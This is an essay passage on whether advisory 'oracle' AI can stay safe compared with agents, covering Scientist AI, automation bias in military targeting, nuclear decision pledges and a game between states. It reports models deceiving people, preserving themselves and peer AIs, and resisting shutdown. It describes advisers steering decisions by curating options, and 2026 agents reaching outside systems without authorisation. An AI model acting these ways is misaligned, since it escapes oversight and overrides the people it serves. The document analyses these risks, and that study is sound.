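Experiments give some support to the general worry. The 2026 paper cites work in which language models deceived people, acted to preserve themselves, recognised that they were being tested, and resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. *AI Safety* adds peer preservation, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. This doesn't seem to help with any task a user has set, and the paper suggests the models may have learned it by imitating people.

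Time reported in 2025 that nearly all the deceptive behaviour had appeared in contrived experiments, including some in which researchers told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, although reports from ordinary use had begun to surface. The models in these experiments had also learned from human text and, in many cases, from rewards. The experiments are good evidence that current training can produce unwanted goals, but they can't show whether the training for Scientist AI would do so.

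Bengio's team replies that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by causing a coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument again depends on *C* and *R*. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a language model by the usual methods and another on the Scientist AI objective, then compare how often they deceive people. The paper suggests fine-tuning an existing model this way to gather evidence, but a full Scientist AI would not start from one, because it might inherit the habits the design is meant to avoid.

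### Modelling agents and choosing what to compute

To forecast a war, an oracle has to model the people who might start it. Some critics worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a scheming general would also scheme. Bengio's team replies that predicting an agent is different from being one, just as a psychologist can predict what a murderer will do without wanting to kill anyone. Scientist AI uses the general's plans as evidence about what will happen, but doesn't choose its answers to advance those plans.

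The reply is convincing as long as the system keeps its model of the general separate from the process that writes its answers. Outsiders can inspect the statements that the Explainer produces, but the network may contain knowledge that never appears in them. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", and the paper says its design solves only part of it. No experiment has yet decided between the objection and the reply.

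Yudkowsky's objection that answering hard questions takes goal-directed work applies to Scientist AI too. To forecast a harvest, it may have to decide which records to search, which simulation to run and when to stop.

Planning of this kind can be harmless. A chess program makes millions of choices about which positions to examine, but it never acts to get a faster computer, because it can only choose positions. In the 2026 paper's design, the planning for Scientist AI is done by separate code that people can inspect. That code may use a tool only to reduce error on the current question, and for any part of it that learns which tools to use, the measure of success should be improvement in *J*.

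This rule avoids rewarding the planner for changing the world, but it also makes accuracy the planner's goal. If the planner had a tool that could rent more computers, using it would often improve the answer, and the problem with the harvest forecast would return. The design's safety therefore depends on which tools the planner has as well as on the Predictor. LawZero has not yet published a test of such a planner.

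### When a program carries out the advice

Even a goalless adviser can become part of an agent if a short program carries out its answers. This objection has the strongest practical support, since many coding agents already work this way, with a language model in the adviser's place. Bengio and colleagues accept the objection, giving the example of someone who asks the system how to build a dangerous weapon and keeps feeding the results back to it.

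*AI Safety* describes an arrangement in which an outside program receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, while Scientist AI forecasts their effects. The goal is kept in the program so that inspectors can read it there instead of searching for it inside a neural network. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. It adds that LawZero is now working on such agents.

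The program that blocks harmful answers is also separate from the Predictor, so whoever controls the installation can remove it. A ministry that wanted an agent could connect an honest predictor to its own systems, give it a goal and switch off the blocking program. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for security around the system and laws on its use, both of which would have to withstand commercial and military pressure to let the system act.

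## Whether officials judge the advice or defer to it

Even an adviser with no goals of its own will sometimes be wrong, and the usual safeguard is that a person decides whether to follow its advice. This safeguard can fail through automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice too readily, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it despite good reason to think it is better than one's own judgement.

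Deferring to a system and rejecting its output can both kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

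Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission if he orders a strike on a school because the system marked it as a barracks, and an error of omission if he overlooks a tank column because the system raised no alert. Most experiments measure only errors of commission, since it is easier to give people a wrong answer than to study what they fail to notice.

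### What a person needs in order to judge

A reviewer needs time to examine the recommendation, information that didn't come from the same system, enough competence to recognise a mistake, and the authority to refuse. These depend on one another. An hour for review is of little use to an officer who can only reread the system's summary, and an expert who spots an error can't stop a strike if her commander treats every refusal as a delay she has to justify.

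War makes most of this harder to provide. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites research showing that automation bias grows with workload, time pressure and high stakes. An adviser much more competent than the people it advises is also a problem. An essay in *War on the Rocks* describes hypothetical commanders who receive brilliant strategies from "alien oracles" whose reasoning they can't follow. These commanders would still give every order, but they would be carrying out the machine's plan.

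A simple calculation shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose a system's recommendations are right with probability *a*. An officer stops a share *s* of the wrong ones, but also stops a share *r* of the right ones. Her review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

(1 − *a*) · *s* > *a* · *r*.

If the system is right 90% of the time and an official catches half of its errors, her review improves the results only if she rejects fewer than about 5.6% of its good recommendations. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%. An ordinary reviewer could therefore improve the results of a mediocre adviser but worsen those of an excellent one.

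This counts all mistakes equally, which is rarely right when people's lives are at stake. If striking the wrong target is five times as bad as missing a legitimate one, the officer using the 90% system can reject up to 28% of its good recommendations and still do more good than harm. A reviewer is most valuable where the machine's errors would cause serious harm and a delay would cause little.

Accurate systems also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

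### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which could be wrong, and were allowed to change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

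People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people come to understand its limits as they learn more.

However, people can change their answers for reasons other than bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow a tested algorithm.

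Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

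The cadets were also about twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or an AI. This is close to how one would want an officer to behave.

It is less clear that military training explains the result. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted comparison accounted for this. They had volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become familiar. They were also students in a quiet setting, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

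The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of these rounds and the public in 45%, and concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 44% figure is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis kept only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, but keeping only disagreements should have left far fewer. The 44% therefore probably includes many rounds in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

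### Soldiers, doctors and the effect of explanations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting by testing Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reproduced by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 participants. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

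This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust machines. But the experiments measured aversion by comparing AI advice with advice from human analysts. An officer can trust an AI less than an analyst and still approve most of what it recommends. One of Schneier's readers also wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

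Making people less averse to advice is useful only if they can still reject it when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

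In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time.

| Situation | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with a supporting citation |
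|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

A citation seems to have made the physicians more willing to believe the model in general, but no better at telling when to believe it. The two studies may differ because a source helps readers who open it and compare it with the answer, but misleads those who take its presence as proof. Similarly, an intelligence officer who gets a recommendation that refers to an intercepted call can listen to the call or simply feel reassured that it exists.

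The physicians and the people identifying aircraft formed their own opinion before they heard the advice, so they could notice when the two disagreed. Officers who first see a building after software has marked it as a target have no earlier opinion to compare with the software's. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias in systems that start with the recommendation, as many targeting systems do.

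### Maven and the speed of targeting

The largest advisory system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. It marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, then recommends which aircraft or other weapon to use against each target.

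Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Maven has grown quickly during the American war with Iran. In September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one target every four minutes, but many teams work at the same time, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a particular target.

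People reviewing Maven's recommendations could have little time for each one. The head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that about 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person team from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This assumes the system runs at full capacity, and a unit could decide to work much more slowly.

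Commanders could use the time saved by a faster system to check each target more carefully, but they may not want to. They could just as easily use it to strike more targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology, in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), that forces usually work through their prepared list of targets after about two weeks of war and then face growing pressure to find more.

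Independent information may also become scarcer. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that the military used to analyse data. A single system is simpler to use, but an officer who doubts a recommendation may have to check it in the same system that produced it, and an error in the underlying data would affect both the recommendation and the check.

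To judge how well people check Maven's advice, outsiders would need to know how often officers reject a recommendation and how often those rejections turn out to be right. They can't work out either from the number of users and targets.

### Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

The most serious fears about automation bias come from the war in Gaza, where the Israeli army used the Gospel and Lavender systems to help generate targets. *Black Box Warfare* repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

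The Israeli army rejected this account in 2024. It denied using AI to identify people as terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. Drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation, they think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement.

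If this is right, officers weren't simply deferring to a machine, but that doesn't make their individual reviews any more meaningful. Suppose commanders decide that a 90% probability is enough to put a person on a target list. If 37,000 people each just meet that standard, about 3,700 of them would be listed by mistake. The commanders made the important decision when they chose the threshold. An officer who follows their rules perfectly will approve most of the mistakes, so better training would do little to prevent them.

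### Chatbots as advisers to officials

The US military also uses general-purpose language models. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, according to Newsmax, but the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the model's safety restrictions. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models and had begun to deploy versions of leading models adapted for military use.

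Replacing a model creates a problem for users who have learned when to trust the old one. An analyst who knows that a model is reliable on ship movements and poor at estimating troop numbers can't assume that its replacement has the same strengths. The analyst has to test the new model, even though it may look identical on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues note that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with AI advice in their command structures, and Ukraine uses several systems that turn battlefield data into recommendations. Officials also consult ordinary chatbots. Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a conference, "Chat and I are really close lately." Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026) reports that he used a chatbot to predict supply shortages and make personal decisions, and encouraged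 his subordinates to do the same.

The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a second opinion, which drew criticism in Sweden. A politician who has already formed a view can ask a chatbot for a second opinion fairly safely, because he can compare its answer with his own view and with what his staff have told him. He loses much of that protection if his staff asked the same chatbot before they briefed him.

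### Rules on human judgement

International rules recognise automation bias but mostly leave it to each state to deal with. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

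A United Nations group of experts has been negotiating possible rules on autonomous weapons. Its draft text of May 2025 included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, according to Kahn and colleagues. But a system that only recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon, so the rules may not apply to it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the laws of war place obligations on people, who can't transfer them to a machine. For example, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An AI system may inform that judgement but should not replace it. This position applies to AI advisers as much as to weapons, though it doesn't settle how thoroughly a commander must check an AI system's advice.

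Some governments want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, while others prefer "appropriate human judgement". Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably and that there is no agreed way to measure either. An army that gives its officers 20 seconds to judge the advice could therefore claim to meet the standard, as could one that gives them an hour.

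A more useful rule would specify steps an inspector can check. It could require officers to record their own assessment before seeing the machine's, or set a minimum review time for strikes near civilians. Commanders could also insert known false targets into the recommendations during exercises and count how many their officers catch. This would measure *s* in the formula above, and the share of good targets the officers reject would give *r*.

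### What a pledge on nuclear weapons leaves open

The strictest promises concern nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Such a pledge rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the person who decides.

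Suppose a president's staff have ten possible responses to a reported attack and ask an AI to choose three for the briefing. The president always picks the response he likes best among those he sees. To get him to pick his eighth favourite, the AI can present it with his ninth and tenth. By choosing the list, it can bring about any of his top eight responses without overruling him. In general, an adviser that picks *k* options out of *n* can lead a decision-maker to any of his top *n* − *k* + 1 options.

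An AI without goals wouldn't do this deliberately, but it could leave out a good option because its training data contained few examples of it, or because it predicted that the president would reject it. The president can't easily notice the omission. He can refuse all three options and ask for more if he has time and suspects that something is missing.

The same thing can happen much lower in the chain of command. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a crowded screen. The commander still decides whether to strike it, but the system has already determined which building he will consider. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) predicts that AI will play a growing part in selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating during crises, even if it never receives authority to launch nuclear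 weapons.

Officers may be less wary of this kind of influence than of a machine that fires. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in hypothetical military uses of AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". The officers trusted AI more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, even though strikes depend on accurate intelligence. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how closely they would check an intelligence report in a crisis.

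A promise that covered advice would have to apply to the steps before the final decision. A government could require that at least one assessment of any suspected nuclear attack come from people who had not used AI, and that the president's briefing list the options his staff had dropped. Both requirements would take time, and a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. They would be easier to meet in a crisis that develops over days or weeks, when officials decide which forces to put on alert and which threats to make.

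## The benefits of advice alone and the pressure to let the adviser act

Having people review an AI's advice takes time and money. Governments and companies will keep doing it only if advice alone gives them most of what they want from AI, or if they think letting the AI act is too dangerous.

Much of what people and governments want from AI is information. A chemist wants to know which compound will block a virus, and a finance ministry wants to know how a tax will affect rents. Both already have people and equipment that can act on the answer.

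### Better experiments, plans and safety research

Advice from a language model has already helped physicians answer medical questions more accurately. A more capable adviser could also tell researchers which experiment to run. Bengio and colleagues argue that choosing experiments doesn't require an agent, because people can work out the best one from a system's predictions.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely and a laboratory can afford one test. Test 1 comes out positive 90% of the time if theory A is true and 10% of the time if theory B is true. For test 2, the figures are 60% and 40%. A common way to compare tests is by how much each should reduce uncertainty, measured in bits:

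*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of theory A. Before the test, *H*(0.5) is 1 bit. Whichever way test 1 comes out, one theory will then have a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Test 2 leaves 0.97 bits, so it would teach the laboratory almost nothing. The adviser only has to supply the four percentages, and it gains nothing from the laboratory's choice.

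*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests that an oracle advising on policy offer several options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each. Suppose one flood barrier costs £1 billion and protects 90,000 people, another costs £600 million and protects 70,000, and a third costs £1.1 billion and protects 80,000. The adviser can drop the third without knowing the government's values, because the first is cheaper and protects more people. The choice between the other two depends on what else the government could do with the £400 million saved by building the cheaper one, and the adviser can leave that choice to ministers.

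Drexler also explains how developers could train an adviser to find good plans without giving it a reason to manipulate anyone. Suppose plan A would save 1,000 lives if a health ministry adopted it, and plan B would save 800. If the adviser describes both honestly, the ministry has a 50% chance of adopting A and a 90% chance of adopting B. An adviser that tries to save as many lives as possible will prefer B, which saves 720 on average, to an honestly described A, which saves 500. It could save even more, 950 on average, by exaggerating A's merits until the ministry was 95% likely to adopt it.

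An adviser scored on how many lives its plan would save *if adopted* recommends A. Exaggerating wouldn't raise its score, because the score doesn't depend on the chance of adoption. The ministry may still reject the best plan, which is a drawback of leaving the decision to people. Drexler warns that competition could undermine this solution. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular advisers may be the ones that tell people what they like to hear.

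An adviser could also help make later AI systems safe. It could look for faults in a proposed design, predict how the system would behave in untried conditions, and suggest tests. Drexler suggests having some systems propose designs and others compete to find faults in them. Such advice is most useful when engineers can confirm the faults the adviser reports. It is much less useful when the adviser says a design has no faults, because people may have to build the system to check.

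The same help would make dangerous agents easier to build. Drexler accepts this, and thinks somebody will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. Safety advice therefore has to reach people and persuade them before anyone builds such agents.

### What people lose by waiting

The most obvious loss is speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that an AI could do and 10 on human review. If the AI does its part 100 times faster, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days. Skipping the review would then shorten the project by 92%, compared with 10% before. The temptation to skip it is far greater, even though the review is as fast and useful as it was.

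In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition will push people out of decisions. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest step limits a process. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A rival that trades without the person could be far faster.

Speed matters much less for strategic decisions. Drexler expects machines to take over tactical tasks such as guiding missiles, but sees little reason for leaders to hand over strategy. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for very fast responses. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader usually has time to consider them.

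When time is short, Drexler says, the leader could choose quickly from the list. But whoever drew up the list would then make much of the decision, as with a president's nuclear briefing.

Another possible loss is the ability to experiment. Suppose researchers want to find which of 1,000 concentrations of a drug is the lowest that kills a cell. Ten tests at evenly spaced concentrations, all planned in advance, narrow the answer to about 91 possibilities. If they instead use each result to choose the next test, halving the remaining range each time, ten tests narrow it to one. Gwern cites similar results in statistics and machine learning as evidence that a system learns far more from data it chooses itself.

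But an adviser can recommend the next concentration, let a technician run the test, and get the same ten results as an agent would. If each test takes an hour and each approval takes a day, the work takes about ten days instead of ten hours, so the adviser is again slower. It learns less than an agent only when a task needs too many trials for a person to approve them all, as when a robot learns to grip objects.

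A system can also learn from whether its decisions succeed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, began by predicting the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Because the rules of Go are known exactly, it could do this inside a computer, without access to the outside world. Nobody can simulate a peace negotiation exactly, so an adviser on diplomacy can read about how past negotiations ended but can't try thousands of approaches and keep those that worked.

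### Google Maps and the default form of AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers on AI risk for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He contrasted agents with what he called tools. His example of a tool, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* records, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but has no goal of getting him anywhere.

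Karnofsky described a tool as a program that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Since nearly all existing software kept the calculation separate from the step that followed, he thought programmers could choose the safer version. He expected general AI to be a tool by default, and thought such a tool might help so much with AI safety that earlier theoretical work would no longer matter.

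Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that Karnofsky's description hides most of the difficulty. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a good plan, and explain it. Karnofsky hadn't said how it would do any of this. A chess computer that recommends a pawn move can give its reasons only as billions of possible continuations. If its makers require plans to be understandable, the program has to model the user and choose among explanations by their effect on him, which is no longer much like displaying a map.

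Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful planner could be simple. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A system that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs.

He thought Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software too. People notice programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and a factory robot doesn't flash lights on a worker's bracelet to suggest how to move. Most programs act because asking a person wouldn't be worth the trouble.

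An April 2023 LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, was about how Karnofsky's prediction had turned out. He could have claimed some success then, because the best-known general AI systems were chatbots that answered questions and had learned most of what they knew by predicting text rather than by acting.

By 2026 the leading developers were selling agents. The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete without help half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

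Karnofsky's view has been a poor forecast of what companies would build. His claim that a general tool is possible has held up better, because the models that companies run as agents still answer questions when nobody gives them the means to act. An AI can also do a long task without acting on the outside world. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts ran as an agent, but its readers received only papers. Yudkowsky was right that most software would act, but that doesn't show that a safe tool is as hard to design as he thought.

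### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people want results, and advice is only a substitute for them. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to be at their destination without driving there. Law and fear of disaster may delay the change from advisers to agents, but the pressure for it never goes away.

Gwern uses chess to show how human involvement can lose its value. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The comparison with government is imperfect because everyone agrees what counts as winning in chess. Overruling a chess program is usually an error, but a minister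 who overrules an adviser may want something the adviser wasn't told about.

Gwern also makes the bolder claim that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. Any agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so a well-trained agent should do at least as well as a tool where actions don't help, and better where they do. These actions include choosing which parts of an input to study, how long to think about a hard problem, which examples to learn from, and how to design the next network.

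Nearly all of these actions take place inside a computer. An oracle in a locked room could spend longer on a hard question, and its developers could let it choose examples from a stored library. Gwern's evidence is therefore a good reason not to build an oracle that follows a fixed calculation, but a much weaker reason to think an oracle needs the power to act on the world. Training a system to make these internal choices could still produce goals that nobody intended.

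Later developments partly support both sides. Rewards for successful actions have quickly raised models' scores in mathematics and programming. Gwern had written that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", but these models had already gained knowledge and considerable ability by predicting stored text before they received any such rewards.

### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler answers the argument for agents by saying that nobody needs a single agent that can do everything. People value AI for particular services, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. No single service requires every ability, and a system that can develop new services on request is already general in the sense that matters. He concludes that self-improving general agents offer "no compelling value".

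He describes how this might work in engineering:

1. One component talks with the client and turns the conversation into a rough concept.
2. Another turns the concept into exact specifications.
3. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.
4. People and other AI systems compare the designs that pass, and people decide what to build.

Engineers can test each component separately, replace it, or have a competing component check its work. No component's task involves changing its own structure or pursuing goals in the wider world. Human involvement also adds value, because the design is meant to give people what they want and only they can say whether it does.

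Drexler's proposal is less restrictive than an oracle, because his services may include agents with limited tasks and resources, such as a delivery robot. He also admits that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Even bounded services can have large effects when many people use them. Gwern notes that route planners change traffic because so many drivers follow them, and that they can worsen traffic in an area while finding each driver the quickest route.

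The commercial systems of 2026 fit Drexler's account in that users mostly give agents particular jobs with an end point. However, he expected a general agent to be more complex than a set of specialised services, whereas developers found that one language model could translate, write code and plan a project. Adding tools to such a model is often simpler than dividing the work among components. As jobs get longer, the model makes more choices between instructions, so knowing that a job has an end point is less useful for predicting what the model will do along the way.

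### The pauses of 2026

During tests in 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside computer systems without authorisation. Both companies then stopped part of their work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement training aimed at releasing its latest models. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI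 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped plans to release a model in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These decisions are stronger evidence of risk than a critic's warning, because the companies lost time and probably revenue by making them. The September pause is especially relevant because its wording specifically mentions the use of tools, which is much of what separates an agent from an adviser built on the same model. To reduce the danger quickly, OpenAI took away some of its models' means of acting.

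The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would accept such a limit permanently. Those with a stated length lasted weeks, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A company can make up a two-week delay, but it would lose customers for as long as a rule limited it to selling advice while competitors sold agents.

### A game between two states

States face a similar choice, and a simple game shows when each would use its AI only for advice. If both do so, each gets a payoff of 3. If one lets its AI act and the other doesn't, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both let their AIs act, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both give up the benefits of caution. Each state that lets its AI act also lowers both states' payoffs by *c*, the expected harm from accidents that cross borders or a loss of human control. In each cell,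 state A's payoff comes first.

| | B: advise only | B: let act |
|---|---|---|
| A: advise only | 3, 3 | 1 − *c*, 4 − *c* |
| A: let act | 4 − *c*, 1 − *c* | 2 − 2*c*, 2 − 2*c* |

If B restrains its AI, A gets 4 − *c* by letting its own AI act and 3 by holding back. If B lets its AI act, A gets 2 − 2*c* by acting and 1 − *c* by holding back. In both cases, acting is better when *c* is less than 1. Whatever it expects the other state to do, a state that estimates *c* to be below 1 will therefore let its AI act, and one that estimates *c* to be above 1 will hold back.

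Both states would be better off if both held back, whatever the value of *c*. With *c* = 0.5, each ends up with 1 instead of 3. When A starts to act, B loses 2 + *c*, but A's own calculation leaves out that loss.

Faster AI can change the game by raising the payoff for being the only state that acts. Suppose this payoff rises from 4 to 6 and everything else stays the same. Acting alone is now worth the risk if *c* is below 3, but joining a rival that already acts is worth it only if *c* is below 1. With *c* = 2, each state prefers to act if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other acts. A state that moves first can then leave its rival to choose between −1 for holding back and −2 for acting. If both states expected to move first in a crisis, both would act.

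### When the states disagree about the danger

The states are unlikely to agree on *c*. Suppose a disaster would do 50 units of harm to each of them, on the scale of the original table, and *p* is the probability that one state's acting AI causes it, so that *c* = 50*p*. If state A estimates *p* at 1% and state B estimates it at 3%, then *c* is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. That difference of two percentage points, about an event that has never happened, is enough for A to let its AI act while B does not.

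If B is right about the danger, A gets 2.5 and B gets −0.5, when both could have had 3. A's mistake lowers its own payoff by only 0.5 but lowers B's by 3.5. If A is right, B gets 0.5 by being cautious, when it could have had 1 by acting. B loses either way, and its restraint doesn't protect it from A's AI.

Errors in estimating *c* make this worse as the number of states grows. Suppose the true value of *c* is above 1, but each state independently has a 20% chance of estimating it to be below 1. The chance that at least one of two states lets its AI act is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. With six states facing the same threshold, it is about 74%. Whether any state takes the risk depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if most states judge *c* correctly.

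B can try to persuade A, pay it to hold back, or sabotage its project. A payment looks promising because the two states disagree. A estimates that acting is worth only 0.5 more to it than joint restraint, while B estimates that A's restraint is worth 3.5 to B. If B pays 1, A expects 4 instead of 3.5, and B expects 2 instead of −0.5. But B would need to check that A was using its AI only for advice, which is difficult when a short program can turn an adviser into an agent.

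The possibility of payment also gives both states a reason to misstate their estimates. A can claim to see little danger so that B offers more, and B can exaggerate the danger to frighten A into stopping without payment. Each should discount what the other says about *c* and give more weight to evidence that both can examine, such as detailed reports of what agents did in tests. Even then, one government could read the incidents of 2026 as proof that developers can't control their agents, while another could read the pauses as proof that developers notice problems and fix them.

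## What current models advise in war and nuclear crises

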